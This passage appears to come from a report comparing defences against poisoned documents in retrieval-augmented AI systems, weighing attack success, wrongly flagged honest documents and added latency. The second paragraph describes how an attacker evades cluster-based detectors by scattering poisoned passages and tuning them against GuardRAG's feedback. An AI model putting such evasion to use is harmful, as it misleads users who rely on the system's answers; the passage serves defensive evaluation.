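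Other combinations add less. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, 7.2% of attacks succeeded against their trained retriever alone, and none succeeded against their leave-one-out filter, with or without the trained retriever. Training the retriever did raise the share of questions for which the system found the right document, from 25.9% to 31.4%. But because the filter alone stopped every attack, the test can't show whether adding the trained retriever improves security.

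Defences are most likely to fail together when they rely on the same evidence. The near-duplicate test, CoordGuard, GuardRAG and TrustRAG's first stage all check for documents that lie close together, so an attacker who scatters the documents weakens all four. When an attacker used GuardRAG's own feedback to choose five less tightly grouped passages from 15 candidates, attack success rose to 23%, compared with 77% without a defence.

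These methods can also wrongly flag the same honest documents. In GuardRAG's own evaluation, adding genuine paraphrases of correct passages, with no attack, led the system to remove 36% of the harmless documents, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. A company that uploads several pages about one new rule could trigger a batch test at ingestion and then a cluster filter at query time.

*Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026) describes a system that makes up to five extra model calls to check each query. These calls raised the average response time from 2.59 to 8.64 seconds. They also added an estimated 3,500 to 5,000 input tokens per query, which is at least 3.5 billion extra tokens a day for a service handling a million queries a day.

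Reranking is a much faster layer. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) measured one system in which reranking took at most 2% of the response time, while writing the answer took 45% to 50%.

An operator can reduce running time by using a slow defence only on queries that a faster detector flags. If the detector flagged 1% of the million daily queries, RobustRAG's extra running time would fall from 262 hours to 2.6. But the pair could catch no more attacks than the detector alone, because any attack it missed would never reach RobustRAG.
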